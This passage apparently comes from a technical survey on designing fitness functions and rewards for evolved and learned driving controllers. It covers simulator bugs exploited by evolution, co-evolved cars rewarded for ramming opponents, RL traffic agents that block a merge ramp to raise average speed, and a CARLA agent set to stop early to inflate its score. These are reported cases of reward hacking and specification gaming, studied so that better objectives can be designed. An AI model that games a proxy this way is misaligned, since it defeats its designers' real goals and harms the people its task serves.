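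The best drivers from four of their five algorithms scored between 4,861 and 5,078, where the score was distance in metres minus penalties. Inferno, the best hand-written driver in TORCS, scored 4,659, although it calculates its racing line from a full description of the circuit. The best NEAT driver scored 4,581. All these tests used the training circuit, so they show that the evolved drivers can cope with new starting points, but they don't show whether the drivers can cope with new tracks.

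### Faults in the simulator

Varying the starting position and the track does not stop agents from using a trick that works everywhere, and simulator faults often allow such tricks. The best Essex cars hit walls only where the rebound helped them, but a real car can do the same only if it bounces off walls as it does in the simulator.

Several differences between the simulation and the physical system make that doubtful. Togelius and Lucas did not model any particular car or surface, and they acknowledge that the real cars skid in a more complicated way. Their simulated controllers also received each position instantly and without error. The physical system often had a delay of more than 100 milliseconds, during which a car could travel 30 centimetres, nearly twice its own length. If a car turns that late for a rebound, it will hit the wall in the wrong place.

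Some simulator faults reward behaviour that would be impossible or disastrous in reality. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt's fitness function rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

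Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved software was producing forces too large for the program to store, so the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero, as an old mileage counter does after its highest reading. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

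The video game *NERO* (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives) let players train robot soldiers by evolution. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go round obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. They learned to go round only after the developers fixed the bug. Random starting positions would not have prevented this, since the wiggle worked on any wall.

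Another simulator used longer time steps for smaller creatures to save computing time. The creatures evolved bodies with only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The simulator pushed them back out with an upward force, and the creatures used the added energy to vibrate rapidly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact, set a minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step.

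A driving simulator can have a similar weakness. At 14 metres per second and 20 steps per second, a car moves 70 centimetres per step. If the program checks for collisions only at the end of each step, a small car could pass through a thin barrier without registering a hit. Checking the whole path between the two positions prevents this. A designer can also rerun the best car with a much shorter time step, since a trick that depends on long steps should then fail.

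The collection shows that a very high score, or one reached much sooner than expected, is a reason to inspect the simulator. Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur.

### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

Designers can repair a fault once they know about it, but no simulator is exact. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, point out that engineers know roughly where their simulator is unreliable and avoid relying on it there, but nothing makes an optimisation algorithm do the same. In 1997, Nick Jakobi had proposed adding noise to the badly modelled parts so that evolution could not depend on them. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for deciding what needs noise or how to apply it.

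One study compared evolved gaits in a simulator and on a real four-legged robot driven by eight motors. Two numbers determined the robot's gait, and its score was the distance it covered in 10 seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits evolved in simulation averaged 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but only 411 on the real robot. The simulator modelled slipping feet and unstable gaits particularly badly.

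Because only two numbers varied, Mouret and colleagues could map nearly the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real map apparently had only one. Gaits in one region scored high in simulation but did very poorly on the real robot. But many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, so there were good solutions that worked on the real robot, and the search had to be steered towards them.

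Their method adds a second objective, called transferability, which measures how closely a controller's simulated behaviour should match its behaviour on the real machine. It works as follows:

1. The program runs every gait in simulation and records the distance covered, the average height of the robot's body and its final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers test one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population. They measure the mismatch between its real path and its simulated one.
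3. The program uses these few measurements to predict the mismatch for all the other gaits.
4. Selection favours gaits with a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch, treating the two as separate objectives.
5. At the end, the program picks the gait with the longest simulated distance among those above a minimum level of transferability set by the researchers.

The prediction in the third step is a weighted average in which similar gaits count most. If the tested gaits have mismatches *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and their recorded behaviour lies at distances *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on from the new gait, a common form is

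predicted mismatch = (sum of *m*ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²) / (sum of 1 / *d*ᵢ²)

For example, if one tested gait has a mismatch of 1 at distance 1 and another has a mismatch of 9 at distance 2, the prediction is (1 + 9/4) / (1 + 1/4), or 2.6.

The program could instead have used the real tests to predict the real distance directly. Mouret and colleagues argue that this is harder, because the program would have to reproduce the physics of a walking robot from a few tests. Recognising gaits that the simulator gets wrong may take only a simple rule, such as rejecting any robot that bounces unrealistically high.

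With about ten real tests per run, the method found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. On the real robot, they went farther than the gaits from every alternative the researchers tried:

- evolving directly on the robot, with 20 tests;
- evolving in simulation only;
- evolving in simulation and then making small adjustments on the robot;
- predicting the real distance from a few tests.

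The method did not find the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres in reality, because it favoured gaits that the simulator modelled accurately.

The robot was an easy case, with two numbers to optimise and many good solutions. Mouret and colleagues report similar results from a second experiment with a T-shaped maze, but neither experiment involved a racing car. The method should suit the Essex problem, because one real test of a car that relied on rebounds would show a large mismatch and lower the predicted transferability of cars that drove the same way.

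Predicted transferability is also a proxy, and selection can exploit its errors. A gait unlike any tested so far is predicted to transfer about as well as the average tested gait, even if it depends on a serious simulator fault. Testing the most unusual gait in the population reduces this risk, but with ten tests per run some unusual gaits will go untested.

*How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, applies the same approach to unfamiliar surroundings. One objective is performance in a few test settings, and the other is estimated performance in a much larger set. For example, a designer of racing cars could score every car on two tracks, run a few of the cars on twenty, and use those results to estimate how the others would do on all twenty.

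## Scores that depend on other vehicles

When cars are scored in races against members of their own population, their opponents also evolve, so the test conditions change from one generation to the next. Researchers call this competitive co-evolution. If the fitness function compares the two cars in a race, a car can raise its score by driving better or by making its opponent drive worse.

### Two cars at Essex

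In *Arms races and car races*, Togelius and Lucas (2006) put two cars on the same track and varied how much each car's score depended on the other's. Togelius gives the details in his thesis. Each car had eight sensors that detected either walls or the other car, and mutation could switch a sensor from one type to the other. In every generation, the best 50 controllers survived and produced 50 mutated copies. The cars raced three times on each of three tracks.

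The experiment used two scores:

- Absolute fitness is the distance a car covers along the track, here in laps.
- Relative fitness is that distance minus the distance its opponent covers.

The final score was a mixture:

fitness = *p* × absolute + (1 − *p*) × relative

Togelius and Lucas tried values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for *p*, with ten runs of 200 generations for each.

### When a collision pays

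If a car covers *A* laps and its opponent covers *B*, the formula simplifies to

fitness = *A* − (1 − *p*) *B*

Suppose the attacker loses *a* laps by ramming and the victim loses *b* laps. Ramming raises the attacker's fitness whenever (1 − *p*) *b* is greater than *a*.

In a hypothetical race, two equally good cars each cover 2 laps if neither interferes with the other. If the first car blocks the second and pushes it into a wall, the first covers 1.4 laps and the second covers 0.8. The table gives the first car's fitness.

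| Share of absolute fitness (*p*) | Clean race | Ramming | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Ramming |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Ramming |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No difference |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Clean race |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Clean race |

The attacker loses 0.6 laps by ramming its opponent. Under purely relative fitness, it gains 1.2 from the opponent's loss, but under purely absolute fitness it gains almost nothing. The rammed car may drop out of the better half of the population, but a car other than the attacker will probably take its place.

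In the real experiment, the program rescaled both scores to lie between −1 and 1 before mixing them, so the value of *p* at which ramming stopped being advantageous depended on how widely each score varied in the population.

If two cars ram each other and get stuck after half a lap, their relative fitness is 0, the same as after a clean race. The relative scores in any race add up to zero, so the population's average can't show whether its driving is getting better or worse. *Absolute or Relative Fitness*, a short introduction to the subject, describes the lack of a way to measure general improvement as a difficulty of co-evolution. A designer who selects on relative fitness should also record how far the cars get.

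### How the cars drove

Togelius and Lucas first evolved ten populations without opponents, and the best cars averaged 2.49 laps. One of them averaged 2.61 laps alone but only 1.23 in races against a copy of itself, because the two cars collided at the start of almost every race. A car that hit a wall usually stayed there, and a car that spun round often carried on in the wrong direction. One collision could therefore keep the victim from making progress for most of the race, which made ramming unusually effective in this simulation.

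The next table shows how far the co-evolved cars got, in laps, alone and against cars evolved with the same mixture.

| Share of absolute fitness (*p*) | Alone | Against a similar car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 2.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 1.56 |
| 0.75 | 2.32 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Cars evolved with *p* at 0 or 0.25 often tried to collide. With other cars on the track, they covered about one lap, while the other groups covered about one and a half. The groups differed less when they drove alone, so most of the gap came from what the cars did to each other. The drop in distance between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.25 is consistent with a threshold like the one in the invented race, but the standard deviations were about half a lap, so the data can't locate it precisely.

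Togelius shows the cars' paths in three races with early collisions. In one, a car pushes its opponent into a wall. In another, a car tricks its opponent into turning round and driving the track backwards. In the third, the two cars collide repeatedly for half a lap until both are stuck in a corner. *Evolutionary car racing videos* (Togelius, 2006), a blog post from the time of the experiment, likewise reports that cars rewarded for being in front often tried to force each other off the track, while cars rewarded for getting far usually avoided collisions.

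These descriptions of intent come from watching the cars, and the evolved sensors offer little support for them. Cars evolved for relative fitness did not consistently have more sensors for detecting opponents, and one had none, so it could not have aimed at other cars even if it hit them.

### Skilled only against their own kind

The co-evolved cars also raced the cars that had evolved alone. All five co-evolved groups lost on average, by between 0.10 and 0.96 laps. The solo-evolved cars had not trained against opponents, but they were faster and often escaped before an opponent could hit them. Togelius concludes that the co-evolved populations had learned only to race each other.

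He and Lucas then evolved cars against a fixed set of ten solo-evolved opponents, and none of the new cars did better than the old ones. One of the two researchers also raced against the evolved cars, using a keyboard to control his own. The solo-evolved cars drove about as well as he did or slightly better, but he soon learned to knock them into a wall. He beat most of the co-evolved cars just by accelerating hard at the start.

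Reinforcement learning has produced similar specialists. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that racing drones trained alone had an 85 per cent probability of colliding at the first gate when four of them raced. Drones that had trained together could race each other without collisions, but completed only about 60 per cent of races when each flew against copies of itself. Training against varied opponents gave more reliable results.

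### Making blocking less profitable

In a later experiment, Togelius and his colleagues replaced generations with a continuous series of contests, in which a car disappeared after losing twice. They were concerned that a car could win by blocking its opponent, so that slow but obstructive cars would spread through the population. To counter this, they made a car's past defeats count for less if it scored well on its own account. At every contest, the program multiplied a car's number of defeats by

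e^(−*D*(*x* − *x̄*))

Here *x* is the car's absolute fitness, *x̄* is the population's mean and *D* is a constant, set to 0.5. An earlier defeat counts as 0.37 of a defeat for a car that scores 2 points above the mean, and as 2.7 defeats for a car 2 points below it. A blocker that scores poorly itself therefore has little time to spread. In preliminary tests with noisy scores, the rule made fitness rise sooner but not higher.

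A method adapted from Miconi and Channon compares cars when several populations evolve at once. Two cars from the same population each race the same opponent from another population, and the car with the better score wins the comparison. The two cars compete for survival but never race each other, so neither can win by obstructing the other.

### Faster and more reckless motorcycles

A score based on winning can encourage risk even when vehicles don't attack each other. In *Competitive Coevolution versus Objective Fitness for an Autonomous Motorcycle Pilot*, Vrajitoru evolved the settings of a rule-based pilot for a simulated motorcycle. The pilot had information about the road but not about other vehicles, so it could not deliberately block or ram an opponent.

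Vrajitoru compared two ways of scoring a population of 20 pilots. The individual score was the share of 50 reference points that the motorcycle passed, plus a bonus for a short time. In the competitive version, each pilot raced 2, 5 or 10 randomly chosen opponents and earned a point for every win. A pilot won if its opponent crashed or left the road, or if both finished and it was faster.

The best pilot from each method then drove the circuit 100 times. With steering by handlebar only, the results were:

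| Scoring method | Completed circuits | Mean time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 100% | 47.5 |
| Competitive | 95% | 19.8 |

Two human players had times of 79.2 and 97.4, measured the same way. At these speeds, the competitive pilot would beat the individually scored one in about 95 of 100 races and lose only when it failed to finish. Under this rule, going faster is worth the extra crashes as long as it wins more races than it loses.

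The strategy failed when the pilot had to lean into bends, which is harder to control than steering. The best competitive pilots then crashed on every run, while the best individually scored pilot completed 3 of 100 circuits when it combined steering and leaning, and none when it only leaned. Over 100 evolutionary runs, the individually scored populations produced pilots with significantly better individual scores on average in every mode, so the fast steering pilot was one very good result from a less reliable method.

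The same trade-off appears in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The solo-trained drones' higher win rate may make up for their crashes if only first place counts, but the drones trained against varied opponents are the better choice if finishing also counts.

### Is ramming gaming?

Relative fitness rewards a gap between two cars, and a car can widen the gap by holding its opponent back. Togelius and Lucas planned to test whether relative fitness would make cars more aggressive. It did, and they treated the result as a finding. Togelius also posted videos of the "vicious" drivers. Because they did not reject the ramming, it did not count as gaming the fitness function in their experiment.

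In most motor races, officials punish deliberate contact. A relative score with no such rule rewards ramming, which is gaming if the designer wants a driver for those races. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) adds such a rule to its evaluation of agents for a racing video game. An agent drops to last place if it spends too long in contact with other cars or off the course. The limits are the longest times recorded for five versions of an established agent, GT Sophy. Contact time is a proxy for sportsmanship, and it counts against the car that gets hit as well as the car that hits it.

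Blocking without contact is harder to classify, since some defensive driving is a normal part of racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones trained by reinforcement learning with sparse competitive rewards learned to block. One drone forced an opponent to the outside, where it hit a gate frame. The paper presents blocking as evidence of strategy. The drones also adjusted how much risk they took. One reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent but only 8.7 after the opponent had crashed.

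A designer may want some aggression. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a reward for Gran Turismo that increases when an agent overtakes and decreases when it is overtaken or collides. The paper varies the weights of the overtaking and collision terms to produce more aggressive or more timid drivers. Designers who use such terms need to decide before training starts what contact they would accept, or they may end up judging a manoeuvre by whether it won.

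### One controller for every car

On public roads, a designer usually wants all the cars to do well, and can put the same controller in every car and score the whole group. If both cars in the invented race ran the same controller and its score was their total distance, a clean race would score 4 laps and ramming only 2.2, because the total would reflect the damage to the victim as well as the attacker's lost time.

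Huang and Nitschke (2020), in *Automating Coordinated Autonomous Vehicle Control*, evolved controllers for groups of cars and scored them on how much of the track the cars covered. They compared this score with novelty search, which rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before, and with a hybrid of the two. Huang (2019), in *Neuro-evolution search methodologies for collective self-driving vehicles*, reports that the track-coverage score produced the controllers that generalised best to unfamiliar roads, though the hybrid reached the desired performance much earlier.

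Giving teammates identical controllers and scoring them as a group are separate choices. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) note in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* that most studies of evolved teams do both, and they compare all four combinations of identical or different controllers with team or individual selection.

A group score may not be necessary for orderly traffic. In *Selfish vs. Global Behavior Promotion in Car Controller Evolution*, Talamini, Scaini and colleagues (2018) evolved controllers for simulated road traffic, scoring either each car on its own behaviour or the traffic as a whole. Overall traffic performance was comparable under both scores, but the individually scored cars coped better with unskilled drivers among them. The individual, or "selfish", score resembles absolute fitness at Essex, since a car gains nothing from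 another car's loss.

### Cars held on the ramp

A group score can still reward harm to a few cars if the others gain enough. The best-documented driving case comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway where cars had to merge from a ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a trained network set the acceleration of the rest. The designers wanted short journeys without harsh acceleration, but in one version they rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys.

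Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

The two averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and 2 are waiting to join it. For simplicity, every car has one kilometre to travel, and the trial lasts ten minutes.

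| | Highway cars | Ramp cars | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp cars merge | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 67 s |
| Ramp cars stay put | 20 m/s | 0 m/s | 18.2 m/s | At least 100 s |

A stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, because speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time keeps growing until the trial ends.

The failure appeared suddenly as networks got larger, so a designer who had tested only small ones would have missed it. In the traffic simulations, finer control of acceleration also reduced performance on the real goal, while the reward stayed about the same. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors that compared a network's actions with those of a trusted one. Given one acceptable and one problematic network from the ramp experiment, the detectors rated the problematic one as more suspicious 53, 55 and 71 per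 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Later studies have reproduced the blocked ramp. *Correlated Proxies* reports the following results, where the true reward is based on total journey time and values closer to zero are better:

| Driver | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations | −1.15 |
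| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

By this measure, traffic was about 25 times worse after training on the proxy than with the model of human driving. The penalty in the third row discourages the network from spending time in situations that are rare in human driving, such as standing on a ramp indefinitely. The penalty requires a model or recordings of acceptable driving, which a designer of racing cars may not have.

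Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the average-speed proxy and the true reward, measured over whole runs by their own networks. *Correlated Proxies* found a clear positive correlation, but measured it over individual moments of simulated human driving. When people drive, higher speeds generally mean shorter journeys. This relationship fails once a network starts holding cars on the ramp, which the human model hardly ever does.

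*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trained drivers to do well under the worst reward that still had a given correlation with the proxy. These drivers had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier penalty and remained competitive on the true reward. The paper also found that drivers trained with the earlier penalty still entered situations absent from the human driving data, because the network meant to recognise such situations was undertrained. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same traffic problem to test whether comparisons between pairs of runs can correct a faulty reward.

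These studies all use the same simulator and essentially the same proxy, so they confirm that the failure is repeatable in that setup but don't show whether it occurs in other traffic models. None of them used evolution, but a fitness function that averaged speed over all cars would also rank the blocked ramp above the merge.

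## Collision penalties and safety limits

A car can drive dangerously even with no other vehicle nearby, and a fitness function that rewards only distance gives it no credit for keeping a margin of safety. Shi, Chin and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing Using Differential Evolution*, evolved TORCS drivers on distance alone in ten runs, then entered the best driver from each run in ten test races. The driver with the highest score completed only two races, and in seven others it did not finish a single lap. Another driver, which had scored about 2 per cent less, completed all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to noise in the test races, which would do most harm to cars driving at the limit.

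A designer can discourage unsafe driving by subtracting points for each collision, subtracting points for time off the track, ending the trial at the first crash, or ranking safe cars above unsafe ones before comparing distances. In the first generation, the safest car is usually one that doesn't move, so any of these methods can favor cars that stay still.

### A price for each crash

Suppose the score is

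score = metres driven − *c* × number of crashes

Suppose a car scores one point per metre and loses *c* points per crash. A fast driver that covers 1,000 metres with two crashes scores 1,000 − 2*c*, so a safe driver that covers 700 metres with none wins only if *c* is more than 150. No car in the first generation drives that well. A typical beginner hits a wall after 50 metres and stays there, which gives it a score of 50 − *c*. A parked car scores 0, so it beats the typical beginner if *c* is more than 50.

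| Penalty per crash | Parked car | Beginner | Fast driver | Safe driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 920 | 700 |
| 100 | 0 | −50 | 800 | 700 |
| 200 | 0 | −150 | 600 | 700 |

No constant penalty works, because it would have to be below 50 for the beginner to outscore the parked car and above 150 for the safe driver to outscore the fast one. A penalty of 100, for example, produces the wrong ranking in both cases.

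A population of parked cars can still improve, because a car that drives 30 metres and stops scores 30. But selection then favours stopping over steering, because with a crash penalty of 200, a car that crashes in the first bend ranks below one that brakes before the bend, unless the crashing car gets more than 200 metres farther. The population may therefore become very good at braking before any car can take a corner.

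Multiplication avoids this conflict. If each crash multiplies the distance by 0.8, the safe driver scores 700, the fast driver 640, the beginner 40 and the parked car 0. Any factor below about 0.84 puts the safe driver first, and any factor above zero keeps the beginner ahead of the parked car. But each crash reduces the car's whole score so far, so a car that is likely to crash again may score higher by stopping.

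### Time off the track

On a track without walls, a designer can subtract points for every second a car spends off the road. This creates the same conflict, with a wider gap between the penalty that discourages beginners from driving at all and the penalty needed to stop skilled drivers from cutting corners. Suppose a car earns one point per metre in a 60-second trial. A beginner that drives at 10 metres per second, leaves the road after 50 metres and gets stuck spends 55 seconds off the road, so a penalty of more than 0.91 points per second puts it below a parked car. A skilled driver may gain 40 metres by cutting across the grass for 2 seconds, and only a penalty of more than 20 points per second ensures that this lowers its score.

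The penalty for breaking a safety limit has to be in proportion to the penalty for a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a reinforcement learning reward from Liang and colleagues that deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. It also deducts 100 points for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane, so one second there loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

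A collision ends the trial under Liang and colleagues' rules, so the car also loses the points it would have scored afterwards, 600 for each second at 60 kilometres per hour. Swerving into the opposite lane for one second to avoid a pedestrian therefore scores higher than hitting the pedestrian if the car has more than 1.5 seconds of driving left, but lower if it has less.

The city-driving simulator CARLA handles off-road driving without a separate penalty. Under its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a car gets no credit for any part of the route it covers off the road. An agent still learning to drive keeps its credit for the metres it drove on the road. A car that takes a short cut off the road gets no credit for that stretch, although it may still save time.

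### Raising the price as the cars improve

The penalty can also start low and rise during the run. In the worked example, it could stay below 50 until most cars get round the first bend, then climb past 150. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes a similar scheme for reinforcement learning. The designer fixes the true weight of a collision in advance, begins training with a much smaller weight and gradually increases it to the true value. According to the paper, the effect of a penalty depends on how well the car already drives. Under a heavy penalty, a car that drives poorly can learn not to drive at all, which is correct given how unsafe it is.

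Raising the collision penalty on a schedule tied to the generation number is risky, because populations learn at different speeds, as they did in O'Connor and colleagues' five trials. A designer could instead keep the penalty below the distance the median car covers per crash, so that it rises only when the driving improves.

Changing the collision penalty during a run makes scores from different generations no longer comparable. If the penalty rises from 40 to 200 points per crash, the score of a fast driver that crashes twice falls from 920 to 600 with no change in its driving. The program has to re-score every survivor with the new penalty, and the designer should record distance and crashes separately.

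Raising the penalty too late lets reckless cars take over the population first. A higher penalty can then select safe drivers only if mutation still produces some. If the penalty passes 500 before a safe driver appears, the fast driver scores lower than the parked car.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* also suggests starting with competent drivers as a solution. In *Evolving Driving Controllers using Genetic Programming*, Ebner and Tiede (2009) added a hand-written TORCS driver to the first generation of some populations. This driver could stay on the road on only two of the five training tracks. After 50 generations, these populations had produced better drivers than those that started at random, with a statistical confidence of 94.7 per cent, just short of the conventional 95.

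Ebner and Tiede did not penalise crashes, so their result shows only that a good start speeds up learning. But a population that already drives 200 metres per crash can tolerate a penalty of more than 150 from the first generation, which is enough for the worked example.

### Ending the trial at the first crash

The program can stop the trial at the first crash and score the distance covered by then, instead of subtracting points. The beginner then scores 50 and the parked car 0, so from the start, driving scores higher than staying parked. If the fast driver first crashes at 400 metres, it scores 400, and the safe driver wins with 700.

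When a car crashes, it now loses the distance it would have covered in the rest of the trial. A beginner stuck against a wall would have covered no more distance, so it loses nothing. A good driver loses a lot if it crashes early, but the loss shrinks to zero by the end of the trial. A reckless car that first crashes at 800 metres scores 800 and still beats the safe driver.

Longer trials make recklessness more expensive. Suppose a fast car drives at 20 metres per second and crashes at random, on average once per 1,000 metres. If it would cover *D* metres in a trial without crashing, its expected score is

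1,000 × (1 − e^(−*D*/1,000))

A safe car drives at 14 metres per second and never crashes.

| Length of trial | Fast car, expected score | Safe car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 451 m | 420 m |
| 60 seconds | 699 m | 840 m |
| 120 seconds | 909 m | 1,680 m |

The fast car's average cannot exceed 1,000 metres, while the safe car's score grows with the length of the trial. The two scores are equal when trials last about 38 seconds, so a designer who shortens the trials to save computing time may end up selecting reckless cars instead of safe ones.

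A reward for finishing also heavily penalises late crashes. Under the function O'Connor and colleagues used, a ship on course to match the target time with a full speed bonus would lose nearly half its score if it crashed 99 per cent of the way through the lap, because it would not receive the lap-time term.

How a fitness function measures progress before a crash also matters. Ebner and Tiede ended a trial when the car left the track, and they write that if two drivers both leave it, the one that leaves later is better. Scoring survival time would favour slow cars, and above all parked ones, which never leave the track. Ebner and Tiede's fitness function avoids this problem by measuring distance.

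Ending trials early also narrows what the population experiences. Few cars reach the later bends until they can handle the earlier ones, although starting cars at random points along the track helps. Selection never tests whether a car can recover from a light bump. Ending trials early would also have ruled out the rebounds of the best Essex cars.

### Ranking safety before distance

A designer who regards safety as a requirement can replace the penalty with a ranking rule. Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a widely used set of such rules in 2000, known as feasibility rules. Applied to cars with a limit on crashes, they compare two cars at a time:

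1. If only one car stays within the limit, that car ranks higher.
2. If both stay within it, the one that drove farther ranks higher.
3. If neither does, the one that exceeds the limit by less ranks higher.

With a limit of zero crashes, the safe driver ranks first, however much farther the fast driver travels. The parked car ranks second because it has not crashed either. The beginner ranks third with one crash, and the fast driver ranks last with two. The limit acts like an infinite penalty for crashing, which makes the parked-car problem as severe as possible, because a car that never moves outranks every driver that crashes.

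Making the limit a matter of progress avoids this. Shichel and Sipper's lap-time rule, for example, requires a car to finish the lap and ranks those that fail by distance. A designer can combine that rule with trials that end at the first crash. Suppose the course is 1,000 metres long and the time limit is generous:

- The safe driver finishes, so it ranks first.
- The reckless car stops at 800 metres and ranks second.
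- The beginner stops at 50 metres and ranks third.
- The parked car ranks last.

This is the ranking the designer wanted, and it needs no penalty weight. The designer still has to choose the time limit carefully. The safe driver covered only 700 metres in the original trial, so it needs about 43 per cent more time, and with a tighter limit the reckless car would win again.

A strict safety requirement also makes selection depend more on luck. A car that crashes in 10 per cent of trials has a 73 per cent chance of completing three trials without a crash, and it then ranks with the cars that never crash. A designer needs about 300 consecutive crash-free trials to be 95 per cent confident that a car crashes in fewer than 1 trial in 100. That is feasible for the final few drivers but rarely for a whole population. Pareto selection treats safety and distance as separate objectives, so the designer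 does not have to put either one first.

### The crash rate a reward accepts

Every penalty weight implies a crash rate that the designer is willing to accept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* estimated this rate for published rewards from reinforcement learning. It examined ten studies closely and compared, under each reward, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total.

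One of the seven functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Another came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA. This function gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 2 points for leaving the lane completely, but only 0.00002 points for the maximum collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0.

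The two remaining rewards do prefer parking to a certain crash, so the paper asked how likely a crash must be before parking scores higher. Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing an intersection, from 2018, shows the method. It deducts 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and pays 1 point for reaching the other side. The paper assumes a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds:

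| Trip | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Staying parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

If a car succeeds with probability *p*, driving and parking are equally good when

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1

This gives *p* = 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if nearly one crossing in six ends in a crash. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 crossings per crash, plus half of the crossing in which it crashes. At 20 metres per crossing, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

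The strictest of the nine rewards allows about one collision per kilometre. According to the paper, that is 2,000 times its rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. By the same arithmetic, Isele and colleagues would have needed a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to require a collision rate as low as those drivers'. In an early population, a penalty that large would make parking score higher than any attempt to drive.

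These figures do not predict how often the trained cars crash. Under all of these rewards, a car earns more by finishing its trip than by crashing, so a learner may become far safer than the reward requires. The low penalty matters most when driving safely reduces speed or progress, because the learner then has little incentive to give up either. The estimates also depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but a 2,000-fold gap would remain large even if those assumptions were considerably wrong.

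### How stopping raised the CARLA score

Multiplicative penalties cannot make a parked car the winner, but they can reward a car for parking later. CARLA's public leaderboard provides the best-documented case. The leaderboard is a benchmark that scores finished driving systems and does not train them, but a designer could use its formula as a fitness function. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the score for one route as

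driving score = percentage of route completed × infraction penalty

The infraction penalty began at 1, and each infraction multiplied it by a fixed factor. *LangProp* (2024) lists the main factors: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

A hypothetical car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. The table shows its score under the old rule and the 2025 rule that replaced it, depending on how far the car drives before stopping.

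| Distance before stopping | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 km | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the old rule, the car scores twelve times as much by stopping after 2 kilometres as by completing the route. If *I* is the factor by which infractions reduce the score per kilometre, and *L* is the length of the route, the expected score after *d* kilometres is roughly

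100 × (*d*/*L*) × *I*^*d*

The score is highest if the car stops at distance *d* = −1/ln *I*, which depends only on how often the car commits infractions, not on the length of the route. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the score can fall as a car completes more of a route at a constant infraction rate, especially on long routes.

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated the best stopping point for their own car, which had learned by imitating a hand-written driving program. They estimated *I* at 0.43, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 kilometres on routes of about 10 kilometres. They then programmed the car to stop after 1.5 kilometres and tested it with and without this rule.

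| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the test town | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Includes the test town | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
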